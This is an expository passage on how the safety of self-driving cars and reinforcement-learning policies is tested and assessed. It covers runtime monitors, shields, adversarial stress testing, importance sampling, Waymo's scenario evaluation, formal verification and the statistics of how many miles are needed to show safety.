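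SMARLA gives a confidence interval with its estimate of the probability of a violation. Zolfagharian compared alarms based on the interval's lower end, the estimate itself and the interval's upper end, with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. If the estimate is 40% and the interval runs from 20% to 60%, only the upper end triggers an alarm at the 50% threshold. Using the upper end gives earlier warnings and misses fewer violations, but it also stops the car unnecessarily more often.

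#### Missed alarms and false alarms

Suppose a car has 100,000 encounters with other road users, and 100 of them would end in a collision without intervention. A developer can make the monitor sensitive enough to catch 95% of the dangerous encounters, with false alarms in 5% of the safe ones. A less sensitive setting catches 70% and gives false alarms in 0.2%. Each alarm makes the car stop. A timely stop prevents the collision, but a needless stop sometimes causes another vehicle to hit the car.

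| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters caught | 95 | 70 |
| Dangerous encounters missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 26% |
| Collisions if 1 needless stop in 1,000 causes one | 10 | 30 |
| Collisions if 1 needless stop in 100 causes one | 55 | 32 |

With these invented figures, the sensitive setting is better if fewer than about one needless stop in 190 causes a collision. The right threshold therefore depends on how safe the fallback is, as well as on the monitor. Stopping is almost harmless in an empty car park but may be dangerous in a fast lane. Also, 98% of the sensitive monitor's alarms would be false, so a human supervisor might start to ignore them.

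A false alarm rate that looks low can still mean frequent false alarms, because a monitor may check the situation many times a second. At ten checks a second, a monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of those checks each gave a separate false alarm, the car would have 36 false alarms an hour.

An alarm can also come too late. A car travelling at 108 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop. If the alarm comes two seconds before the collision, the car will still hit at about 65 km/h. Two seconds might be enough in a car park. A test should therefore count a dangerous encounter as caught only if the fallback had time to work, and should report warning times separately for each operating condition.

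### Shields

The monitors described so far trigger a fallback when they predict trouble. A shield instead checks each action before the car carries it out, and replaces any that would break a safety rule. Waymo's validation layer and PlusAI's Guardrails have a similar role. The policy can remain an opaque neural network, because the shield needs to check only the proposed action.

A simple shield might require the car to be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. If the car's speed is *v*, its reaction time is *t* and its braking deceleration is *b*, it needs a distance of

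$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 54 km/h (15 metres per second), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 26 metres. The shield lets the car hold its speed until it is that far from the obstacle, then applies the brakes. But if the road is wet and the car can slow at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 45 metres to stop. It will hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h, even though the shield worked as designed.

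The guarantee therefore holds only if the shield has the correct position of the obstacle, an accurate model of how the car and other road users can move, and a rule that covers the danger. At least one safe action must also be available, and there may be none when a lorry is close behind and a child runs out in front.

Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that a design satisfies its rules. Israelsen and colleagues explain that these methods give yes-or-no guarantees in settings without randomness, but the proofs become hard to compute in complex, uncertain ones. Designers then have to simplify the model or accept a small probability of breaking a rule. A more cautious model of other road users can restore some certainty, but a car that assumes any vehicle might swerve at any moment may be too cautious to pull out of a junction.

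### Can an incompetent agent judge its own competence?

The main objection to self-assessment is that an agent may be wrong about its abilities where it lacks them. Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate how well they do it. KataGo showed the same pattern in the games it lost to the adversary. A single error in the agent's model could cause this. A driving agent whose model contains no pedestrians behind parked vans will pass the vans too fast and forecast that nothing can go wrong.

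Israelsen and colleagues say their method has two safeguards. The evaluator sets the standard, so the agent can't lower it, and a low score for solver or model quality is a reason to doubt a high score for outcomes. They accept that these safeguards are limited, because most of the data come from the agent's own version of the task.

Their main reply is that somebody else can compare the forecasts with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score,

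$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the forecast probability of success on task *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The score measures the forecasts and not the driving, so an agent that fails every task and forecasts every failure with certainty gets a perfect 0.

The Brier score works well for fairly common failures but is a poor test for rare ones. If an agent's true failure rate is *p* and its forecast is always *q*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Suppose a car crashes once in 1,000 drives but forecasts one crash in 100,000. Its expected score is about 0.0010000, compared with 0.0009990 for a perfectly calibrated forecast. The car underestimates its risk a hundredfold, but its score is only about 0.1% worse. Counting crashes would expose the error, since 100,000 drives would produce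 about 100 crashes instead of the one forecast.

Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose a car forecasts a 1% chance of failure on each of 10,000 drives and fails on 100 of them. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. But if all 100 failures happened on the 500 drives in heavy rain, the true failure rate in heavy rain was 20%, and the forecasts gave no reason to avoid driving in it. An assessor can find this problem by checking calibration separately for each operating condition.

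Independent measurement therefore answers the objection for conditions that testers can name and repeat. In other conditions, a low forecast is safer to act on than a high one, because a mistaken low forecast leads to a cancelled trip, while a mistaken high one may lead to an injury. An operator can reasonably keep a car off the road when it forecasts that it can't manage a trip, even before anyone has shown that its forecasts are well calibrated, but should require outside evidence before relying on a forecast that it can.

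## How are rare dangerous failures found before deployment?

The simplest outside evidence is a count. Testers run the agent in a simulator many times, draw the situations at random with the frequencies they have on real roads, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true failure probability is *p*, the estimate from *n* runs has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

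when *p* is small. Bringing this down to 10% takes about 100/*p* runs, enough to see about 100 failures. For a failure that happens once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. At ten seconds of computing each, they would take one machine about 32 years. A company can spread the work over thousands of machines, but it has to start again whenever it retrains the policy.

Finding a single failure takes fewer runs. About 3/*p*, or three million in this case, give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer who only wants a failure to repair can use even fewer runs by searching for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. A regulator also needs to know how often the car will fail on the road, which a search alone doesn't measure. If a search finds 500 ways the car can crash, those crashes might happen on the road once a week or once a century.

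### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. It trains an adversary that controls the surroundings of the agent under test. Engineers first used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and by 2018 researchers had applied it to autonomous vehicles.

1. The testers list what the adversary may change at each time step, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading, and how probable each change is.
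2. The adversary picks a change, the simulator moves forward one step, and the agent under test reacts.
3. A run that ends in a collision earns the adversary a large reward. A run without one earns a penalty that grows with the distance by which the car missed, so near misses guide the adversary towards collisions.
4. At every step, the adversary also receives the logarithm of the probability of its change, which is a small penalty for ordinary events and a large one for freakish events.
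5. Over many runs, the adversary learns to cause collisions through the most probable sequence of events it can find.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one collision requires a pedestrian to take an action with probability 0.01 and then two actions with probability 0.5 each, while another requires three actions with probability 0.05 each. The first sequence has probability 0.0025 and the second 0.000125, so the adversary selects the first. But the most probable sequence may account for little of the total risk. A thousand sequences with probability one in a million each together contribute ten times as much risk as a single sequence with probability one in 10,000.

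*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a search tool built around a genetic algorithm, which creates new test cases from the most promising old ones.

1. Run the agent from random starting points and keep the episodes (1,500 in the experiments) as the first generation.
2. Score each episode on its total reward, on the probability of a safety violation according to a second model, and on the agent's certainty, which is the average gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions. Episodes with a low reward, a high predicted probability of violation or low certainty are promising.
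3. Join the beginning of one promising episode to the end of another, at a point where the agent was in similar situations.
4. Now and then, alter one moment slightly, for instance by adding specks of dust to a camera image, and run the agent from there.
5. Carry the best episodes into the next generation, and repeat for up to ten generations.
6. Run the final episodes in the simulator and discard any that the agent doesn't reproduce.

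In step 3, two situations count as similar if the agent predicts similar returns for every action. STARLA divides each predicted return by a chosen width *d* and rounds up. With *d* = 5, predictions of 12.1 for braking and 8.3 for holding speed become 3 and 2, as do predictions of 14.0 and 6.2, so the two situations count as similar. This lets STARLA join episodes without simulating them, but some of the joined episodes are impossible. Step 6 checks the episodes and removes many of the impossible ones. If the agent departs from the planned action during this check, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the observation from the planned episode. The researchers argue that the difference between the two observations is usually small enough to pass for sensor noise.

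The STARLA experiments used the same two control problems as those with the SMARLA monitor, the balancing pole and the underpowered car. With 5,441 runs on the pole task, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average and random testing found 1,789. With 2,948 runs on the car task, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. These budgets exclude STARLA's 1,500 initial random runs. With those included, its advantage fell from 32% to 25% on the pole task and from about 20% to 11% on the car task.

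Random testing found a failure in about one run in three on the pole task and one in eight on the car task. Neither agent was close to the standard a road vehicle would need, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well STARLA would find failures that happen once in a million runs. The search also builds new episodes out of old ones, so the number of failures it finds doesn't show how many different weaknesses they represent.

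In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied rarer failures in a simulated driving task and a simulated humanoid. Random testing was sometimes inadequate even when it used as much computing power as the agent's training. They therefore trained a second model to predict, from the starting situation, how likely the agent was to fail. A good agent almost never fails, so this model learned from the failures of weaker versions of the agent. They then tested the good agent in the starting situations where the predicted chance of failure was highest.

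DeepMind (2019) reported that the method greatly improved on random testing and could detect in minutes failures that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed. The method depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same situations as its weaker, earlier versions. If further training has fixed the early failures but introduced a new kind, the method's predictions of failure could direct the search away from the new ones.

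### Estimating how often failures happen

Importance sampling lets testers make dangerous situations more common than they are on the road and then correct for having done so. If *P*(*x*) is the real probability of situation *x* and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i \,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run *i* ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the weight of the failure. It is below 1 for situations that are more common in the test than on the road, and above 1 for situations that are rarer in the test.

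Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. If a pedestrian steps out on half of the test drives instead, 1,000 drives would produce about 500 pedestrians and 50 collisions. Each collision is weighted by the real frequency of pedestrians stepping out divided by the test frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its relative standard error is about 14%. Random testing would need about 5.3 million drives to reach the same precision.

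Now suppose the car also hits 30% of the cyclists who ride towards it on the wrong side of the road, and the test designers made these cyclists rarer in the test than they are on real roads.

| Kind of drive | Share of real drives | Share of test drives | Chance of failure | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.01% | 50% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Cyclist on the wrong side | 0.01% | 0.001% | 30% | 10 |
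| All others | 99.98% | about 50% | 0 | none occur |

The true failure rate is now four in 100,000. But about 99.7% of tests with 1,000 drives would include no collision with a cyclist, and their estimates would still be around one in 100,000. Testers would still calculate a standard error of about 14%, so they would have no sign that the estimate was only a quarter of the true rate. In the remaining 0.3% of tests, a single collision with a cyclist would add 10/1,000 to the estimate and make it about 250 times too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased, even though almost every individual test gives the wrong answer. If the test leaves out such cyclists completely, the errors no longer cancel and every estimate is too low.

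The weights are also correct only if the testers know the real probabilities. If they assume that pedestrians step out on one drive in 10,000 but the real rate is one in 5,000, the true risk from pedestrians is twice their estimate, however many test drives they run.

A test estimates the probability of failure with the smallest standard error when it samples each situation *x* with a probability *q*(*x*) proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where *P*(*x*) is the probability of the situation in normal use and *f*(*x*) is the probability that it leads to failure. If one situation is 100 times as likely as another to end in failure, the test should therefore increase its frequency relative to the other only tenfold. Testers don't know *f*(*x*) in advance, so Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictions in its place.

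### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A drive is a long sequence of events, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for every step:

$$W = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step *k* in situation $s_k$. Suppose the real probability that a nearby car cuts in at a given moment is 0.001, and testers raise it to 0.5. The weight is then multiplied by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, if the car cuts in, and by 0.999/0.5, or about 2, if it doesn't. After 20 such moments without a cut-in, the weight is about a million, and a single crash with that weight would ruin the estimate. Testers should therefore interfere with the traffic as rarely as possible.

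*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to decide when surrounding traffic should endanger the vehicle being tested. The traffic normally behaves like human drivers in recorded data. When a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The network's reward depends on the variance of the final crash-rate estimate, so it learns to interfere where this makes the estimate more precise.

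Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task, in which eight vehicles tried to make the test car crash, because almost all the training data came from uneventful driving. The researchers instead used "dense" reinforcement learning, which removes every uncritical moment from the data and joins the critical ones together. In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

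In that simulation, the test car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in normal traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic, making crashes about 20,000 times as common. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% of its true value, at 90% confidence, took 91,000 drives in the trained traffic instead of 190 million in normal traffic. This reduced the number of drives by a factor of about 2,100, less than the increase in crashes, because the crashes had unequal weights. The reduction was a factor of about 940 for 25-kilometre drives and about 2,400 at a simulated German roundabout.

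The researchers also drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that they would have needed more than 20 million on each with normal traffic. With so few drives, the tests could easily miss a type of crash that the trained traffic seldom causes. One version of their training method produced traffic that led to an underestimate of the crash rate. They could detect this in simulation because they also had the result for normal traffic, but the same check on a track would take more than 20 million drives, which isn't feasible.

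In this work, reinforcement learning controls the traffic, and the car under test can use any kind of software. The traffic included vehicles on different road layouts but no pedestrians or bad weather, though the researchers expect that others could add these with enough data. Because the other vehicles on the track were virtual, the results are weak evidence of how well the car detects real ones.

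These studies date from 2018 and 2023, and neither tested a commercial robotaxi. Developers have since used learned models of traffic for training as well as testing, as PlusAI does for its trucks.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

An adversary can also cause crashes that no driver could have avoided. In one example from Feng and colleagues, three vehicles surround the test car and leave it no way out. To decide which crashes count against a car, testers need a standard for what a good driver would have done.

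Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and parts of Phoenix, Waymo compared its cars with a mathematical model of a sober driver who is watching the developing conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe the tests in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The tests cover situations where someone else does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to respond. They evaluate the whole driving system and don't measure how much any policy trained by reinforcement learning contributes.

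The model driver's response time comes from data on human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops quickly. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever response turns out best. Real drivers have to choose without knowing the outcome, and none is always attentive, so the model driver sets a higher standard than average human driving. That standard still allows some serious crashes. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 84% of the serious injury risk when it was in the responding role.

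Waymo sorted its scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved, and also into two large groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model in every group on two counts:

- The number of collisions, leaving out those in which another road user hits the rear of the car or hits it while it is stationary.
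- The number of collisions with a substantial predicted risk of serious injury. The threshold is 5% for a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Waymo gives the model a faster response time in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes those groups harder to pass. The car must pass in every group, so good results with other cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists. Within a group, however, the car can still do worse than the model in some scenarios if it does better in others.

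The company chose scenarios in which a quick driver would avoid a collision but a slow one might not. If nearly all the scenarios in a group were very easy or impossible, the car and the model would get the same results whatever their abilities. Testers therefore checked whether changing the model's response time changed its collision rate in each group by a statistically significant amount, and added scenarios to the groups where it did not.

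The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The car met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the results for each group, so outsiders can't tell whether the car passed easily or narrowly. They also can't turn the results into a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen on the road.

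Engineers had to use their own judgment when the new software had more collisions than the previous version in a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing. They found that it braked early and hard where the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. They considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the car still met the criteria. Hard braking also creates a risk of being hit from behind, which the tests don't estimate.

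Waymo used a fixed set of scenarios to compare software versions, because an adaptive search would give each version a different test. But developers can improve the car's results on a fixed set without making it equally good at variants of those scenarios. The Go programs that learned to defend against one ring of stones but lost to another had this problem. Kusano and colleagues write that Waymo uses other simulations to look for unknown failures.

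### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every situation in a defined set, whereas testing checks one situation at a time.

Imagine a very small network that receives the car's speed *v* in metres per second and the distance *d* to an obstacle in metres. It calculates

$$b = \max(0,\, v - 0.4d) - \max(0,\, v - 12)$$

and the car brakes if *b* is above 1. The engineers want to prove that it brakes at every speed from 10 to 15 and every distance from 10 to 20. The first term lies between 2 and 11 and the second between 0 and 3, so *b* must be at least 2 − 3 = −1. This bound is too low to prove anything. The next step is to split the problem in two. At speeds up to 12, the second term is zero and *b* is at least 2. Above 12, *b* equals 12 − 0.4*d*, which is at least 4. The car therefore always brakes in this range, and the proof covers infinitely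 many combinations of speed and distance.

Each part of a network that can be on or off, like the second term here, may double the number of cases, so 300 such parts could produce about 10^90 cases. Verification programs can rule out most of them in large batches, and they have proved properties of experimental networks of about this size that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Those networks have only five inputs, while a driving network that processes camera images has many more. Engineers would also have to define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian.

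Even a successful proof may cover less than it seems to. The small network always brakes, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second and slowing at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, so it would still hit an obstacle 10 metres away. To prove that the car avoids collisions, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the car and other road users move, then calculate every position the car could reach. To be safe, these calculations usually overestimate the range of possible positions, and the overestimate can grow with each time step. After a few seconds, the calculated positions may include a collision that could never happen, and the proof fails.

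A successful proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester would have tried. Like a shield's guarantee, it holds only if the sensor data and the model are accurate. Feng and colleagues note that formal methods still face several major challenges with AI systems. They suggest calculating which positions are reachable to help choose the critical moments for testing. For a whole self-driving car, this may be more practical than proving that it never crashes.

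### Does the simulator predict the road?

Most of these methods use a simulator, so if the simulator is inaccurate, the estimated failure rate will be wrong, however precise it is. Importance sampling corrects for simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving, but not for simulated tyres that grip too well or simulated pedestrians that are too easy to detect.

Waymo reduces this problem by reusing real sensor data. Its staff act out most scenarios safely on a test track, and the simulator then changes the positions or speeds of other road users to make a collision more likely. For scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as high-speed ones, the simulator generates the sensor data itself. It also delays each part of the driving software by nearly the longest time that part usually takes to run on the road, so that the simulated car doesn't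 react unrealistically fast.

Before each launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the car can hit without harm. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is at least as far along as the real one at the same moment. A simulated car that is further ahead has usually braked later, so this kind of error makes the car look less safe than it is.

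This is useful evidence, but it covers about 0.5% as many scenarios as the main test. It also compares only the total number of collisions, so the simulator could pass even if its collisions happened in different scenarios from those on the track. Since the car can safely hit only soft targets, the check can't reproduce high-speed collisions with other vehicles. Kusano and colleagues also ran the whole evaluation about ten times and found that the results changed very little, which shows that the simulator is repeatable but doesn't rule out an error that recurs in every run.

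When failures are rare, a simulator can agree with track tests in most scenarios and still miss many of the failures. Suppose testers run the same 100 scenarios in simulation and on a track. The real car fails in four of them, and the simulator predicts two of those failures and no others. The simulator and the track agree in 98% of scenarios, but the simulator has missed half the failures.

The evidence would be more convincing if the developer recorded predictions before the track tests, including some predictions of failure, and reported the results for each scenario. The tests would need to cover each operating condition for which the developer relies on simulation. Waymo repeated its whole evaluation with simulated light fog, but the results are evidence about real fog only if someone shows that simulated fog affects the car's cameras and lidar in the same way. The developer would also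 need to repeat the comparison after major changes to the simulator or the policy, since a new policy may exploit a simulator error that the old one never encountered. The Tartu policy exploited a simulator error when it drove around the end of the red-light line.

### Scenarios that nobody thought of

An adversary can only use what the simulator contains. If the simulator doesn't include police officers, for example, searching it won't reveal that the car ignores their hand signals.

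Waymo built its list of scenarios from crash records, recordings of human driving and a systematic combination of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts. Before expanding from the suburbs of Phoenix to denser areas, it measured how the new streets differed. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so Waymo added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd. It also added a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

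The company then checked the list against its own road tests. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else, and 106 of them (25%) were not covered by the list. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Leaving a parking space or driveway is an ordinary manoeuvre, so even a long, systematic list can miss situations that arise in everyday traffic.

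The team added the missing scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues argue that the list becomes representative as this process continues. To confirm this, Waymo would need to repeat the review with new road tests and show that the share of missing scenarios keeps falling. The Good-Turing estimate is a simple statistical measure of how much is still missing. It puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events. If 21 kinds of conflict had each appeared once among the 419 collisions, that chance would be about 5%. The estimate applies only to the roads and conditions where the events were collected, so a new city would require new data.

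Testing is likely to find new kinds of failure more and more slowly, because the common ones tend to appear first. If each new kind takes twice as long to find as the one before, doubling the testing time finds only one more. Zolfagharian accepts that no testing method is guaranteed to find every safety violation, and therefore combines STARLA, a testing method, with SMARLA, a safety monitor. But the monitor can learn only from recorded violations, so it may miss the same failures as the tests.

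## How much driving is needed to show that a system is safe enough?

Testing on real roads avoids simulator errors and can include situations that no tester thought of. But serious crashes are rare, so a system has to drive a very long way before a clean record is good evidence that it is safe. The record also measures the performance of the whole car, not of any policy inside it trained by reinforcement learning.

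### The bound for failure-free driving

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of a failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A system that fails more than 3/*n* times per mile on average has less than about a 5% chance of completing *n* miles without a failure. Statisticians therefore say that a failure-free record of *n* miles shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. After 3 million failure-free miles, for example, the bound is about one failure per million miles.

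This doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the calculation to deaths on US roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs, a system would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance would be about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and about 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

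The human rate has changed since then. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, projects 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which makes the requirement 272 million miles. The agency's latest estimate, for the first half of 2026, is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). That raises the requirement to 294 million miles, although death rates are usually lower in the first half of the year. At the 2021 rate of 1.38, about 217 million miles would have been enough.

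The mileage required depends even more on the place than on the year. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimates 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi. Showing that a system is as safe as local drivers would take about 611 million miles in Massachusetts and 187 million in Mississippi.

### Showing an improvement over human drivers

A system has to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing this test. If its death rate were 20% below the 2013 human rate, it would have a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If its rate were a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%.

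*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains why a test under ISO 21448 is invalid if testers keep driving after a death until the record looks good again. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without a component fault, uses the same failure-free formula. A test that allows one death from the start needs about 435 million miles. If a team accepts either 275 million miles with no deaths or 435 million with one, a system with the human death rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that chance again.

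A test that expects some deaths can show a modest improvement, but it takes far longer. If *H* is the human death rate and λ is the system's true rate, the distance is roughly

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta}}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the distance required.

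Kalra and Paddock calculate that a system 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles of testing, or 518 years with the same 100 cars. In that distance, the system would cause about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers. A system only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. Without the 80% requirement, 5 billion miles would be enough for the 20% improvement, but the test would have only an even chance of detecting it. Even measuring a death rate to within 20%, with no comparison to humans, would take 8.8 billion miles.

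A regulator could ask only for evidence that the system is at most slightly worse than human drivers, using the non-inferiority test that Kalra and Paddock mention. If the system is really 20% safer and the regulator accepts anything up to 20% worse, the gap to detect doubles and the required distance falls to about 2.8 billion miles.

All these distances are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, but it is an estimate that changes over time. Allowing for this would increase the mileage further. The 100-car fleet, however, is out of date. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had passed 200 million miles. A large fleet can now realistically drive the failure-free minimum, but billions of miles are still a long way off.

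### Counting injuries, crashes and insurance claims

The distances shrink for outcomes that happen more often. Kalra and Paddock give these figures at 95% confidence:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
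| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes because seat belts and airbags, which driverless cars will still have, prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated from Kalra and Paddock's graph that this would require about 1 million miles of driving, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

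His argument works if driverless cars' crashes are about as deadly as human drivers' crashes. At the rates in the table, there is one death for every 174 reported crashes. Suppose a driverless system halves crashes to 95 per 100 million miles, mostly by avoiding low-speed bumps, but its remaining crashes are three times as deadly. It would cause about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, 50% more than human drivers. The crash figures would show a large improvement long before anyone had enough data on deaths to see the harm. Seat belts and airbags also don't protect a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect.

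Counts of minor crashes are also less reliable than counts of deaths. Many drivers never report a scraped bumper, while a company may have to report every contact. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true rates for human drivers could be about 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would seem worse than human drivers if compared with the reported crash rate, but better if compared with the estimated one.

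Insurance claims avoid some of this problem, because an insurer can count them the same way for both kinds of driver. If human drivers caused one injury claim per million miles (an invented figure), 3 million claim-free miles would be enough to show that a system matches them. But a claim depends on somebody asking for money and on who is legally responsible. If a car brakes too hard and gets hit from behind, its insurer may receive no claim, even if the braking contributed to the crash.

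An assessor could use these outcomes to detect a bad system early. To use them as evidence about deaths, the assessor would also need to compare the severity of the crashes, including impact speeds and how many involved pedestrians or cyclists.

### Combining road miles with earlier evidence

The 3/*n* bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the car went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a rate as low as one death per 100 million miles, and when the road data contain few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the prior the assessor picked.

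In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only statements that the evidence can support. The calculation then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to self-driving cars and to records that include failures.

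In the main example, the developer aims for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the system meets this goal. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the system is at least as safe as human drivers.

1. In the worst case for a record without deaths, a system that meets the goal only just meets it. Its death rate, ε, is 1.09 per 10 billion miles.
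2. The remaining 10% of the probability goes to a system just over the acceptable limit, *p*, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This kind of unsafe system is the hardest to expose by driving.
3. The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the system is safe. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to improve by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.11.
4. After *n* miles without a death, the odds improve by a factor of $e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$. This reaches 2.11 when *n* is about 69 million.

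So 69 million miles without a death are enough, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the assessor's initial confidence is 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million. At 50% it is about 273 million, almost the same as in the simple test. At 95% it is zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

The initial confidence therefore matters as much as the driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. If the car's safety depends mainly on a learned policy, much of the initial confidence will come from simulation, and a simulator error could make that confidence far too high. With this method, the assessor doesn't have to assume a particular shape for the prior distribution, but still has to justify the initial 90% confidence.

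Under the same assumptions, a single death also raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or engine can always fail. Once a death has happened, the least favourable prior puts the safe system at this minimum rate. A death would be almost impossible at that rate, so the death counts heavily against the system being safe. An assessor with good evidence for a higher minimum rate would need fewer miles.

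No single prior distribution is cautious for every question. Zhao and colleagues show that if an assessor takes the worst-case prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, and uses it for another, the result can be too optimistic.

Poor records can cause the same kind of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. As long as it makes no errors, recording the type of failure doesn't change how many correct decisions it needs to show that it is safe enough.

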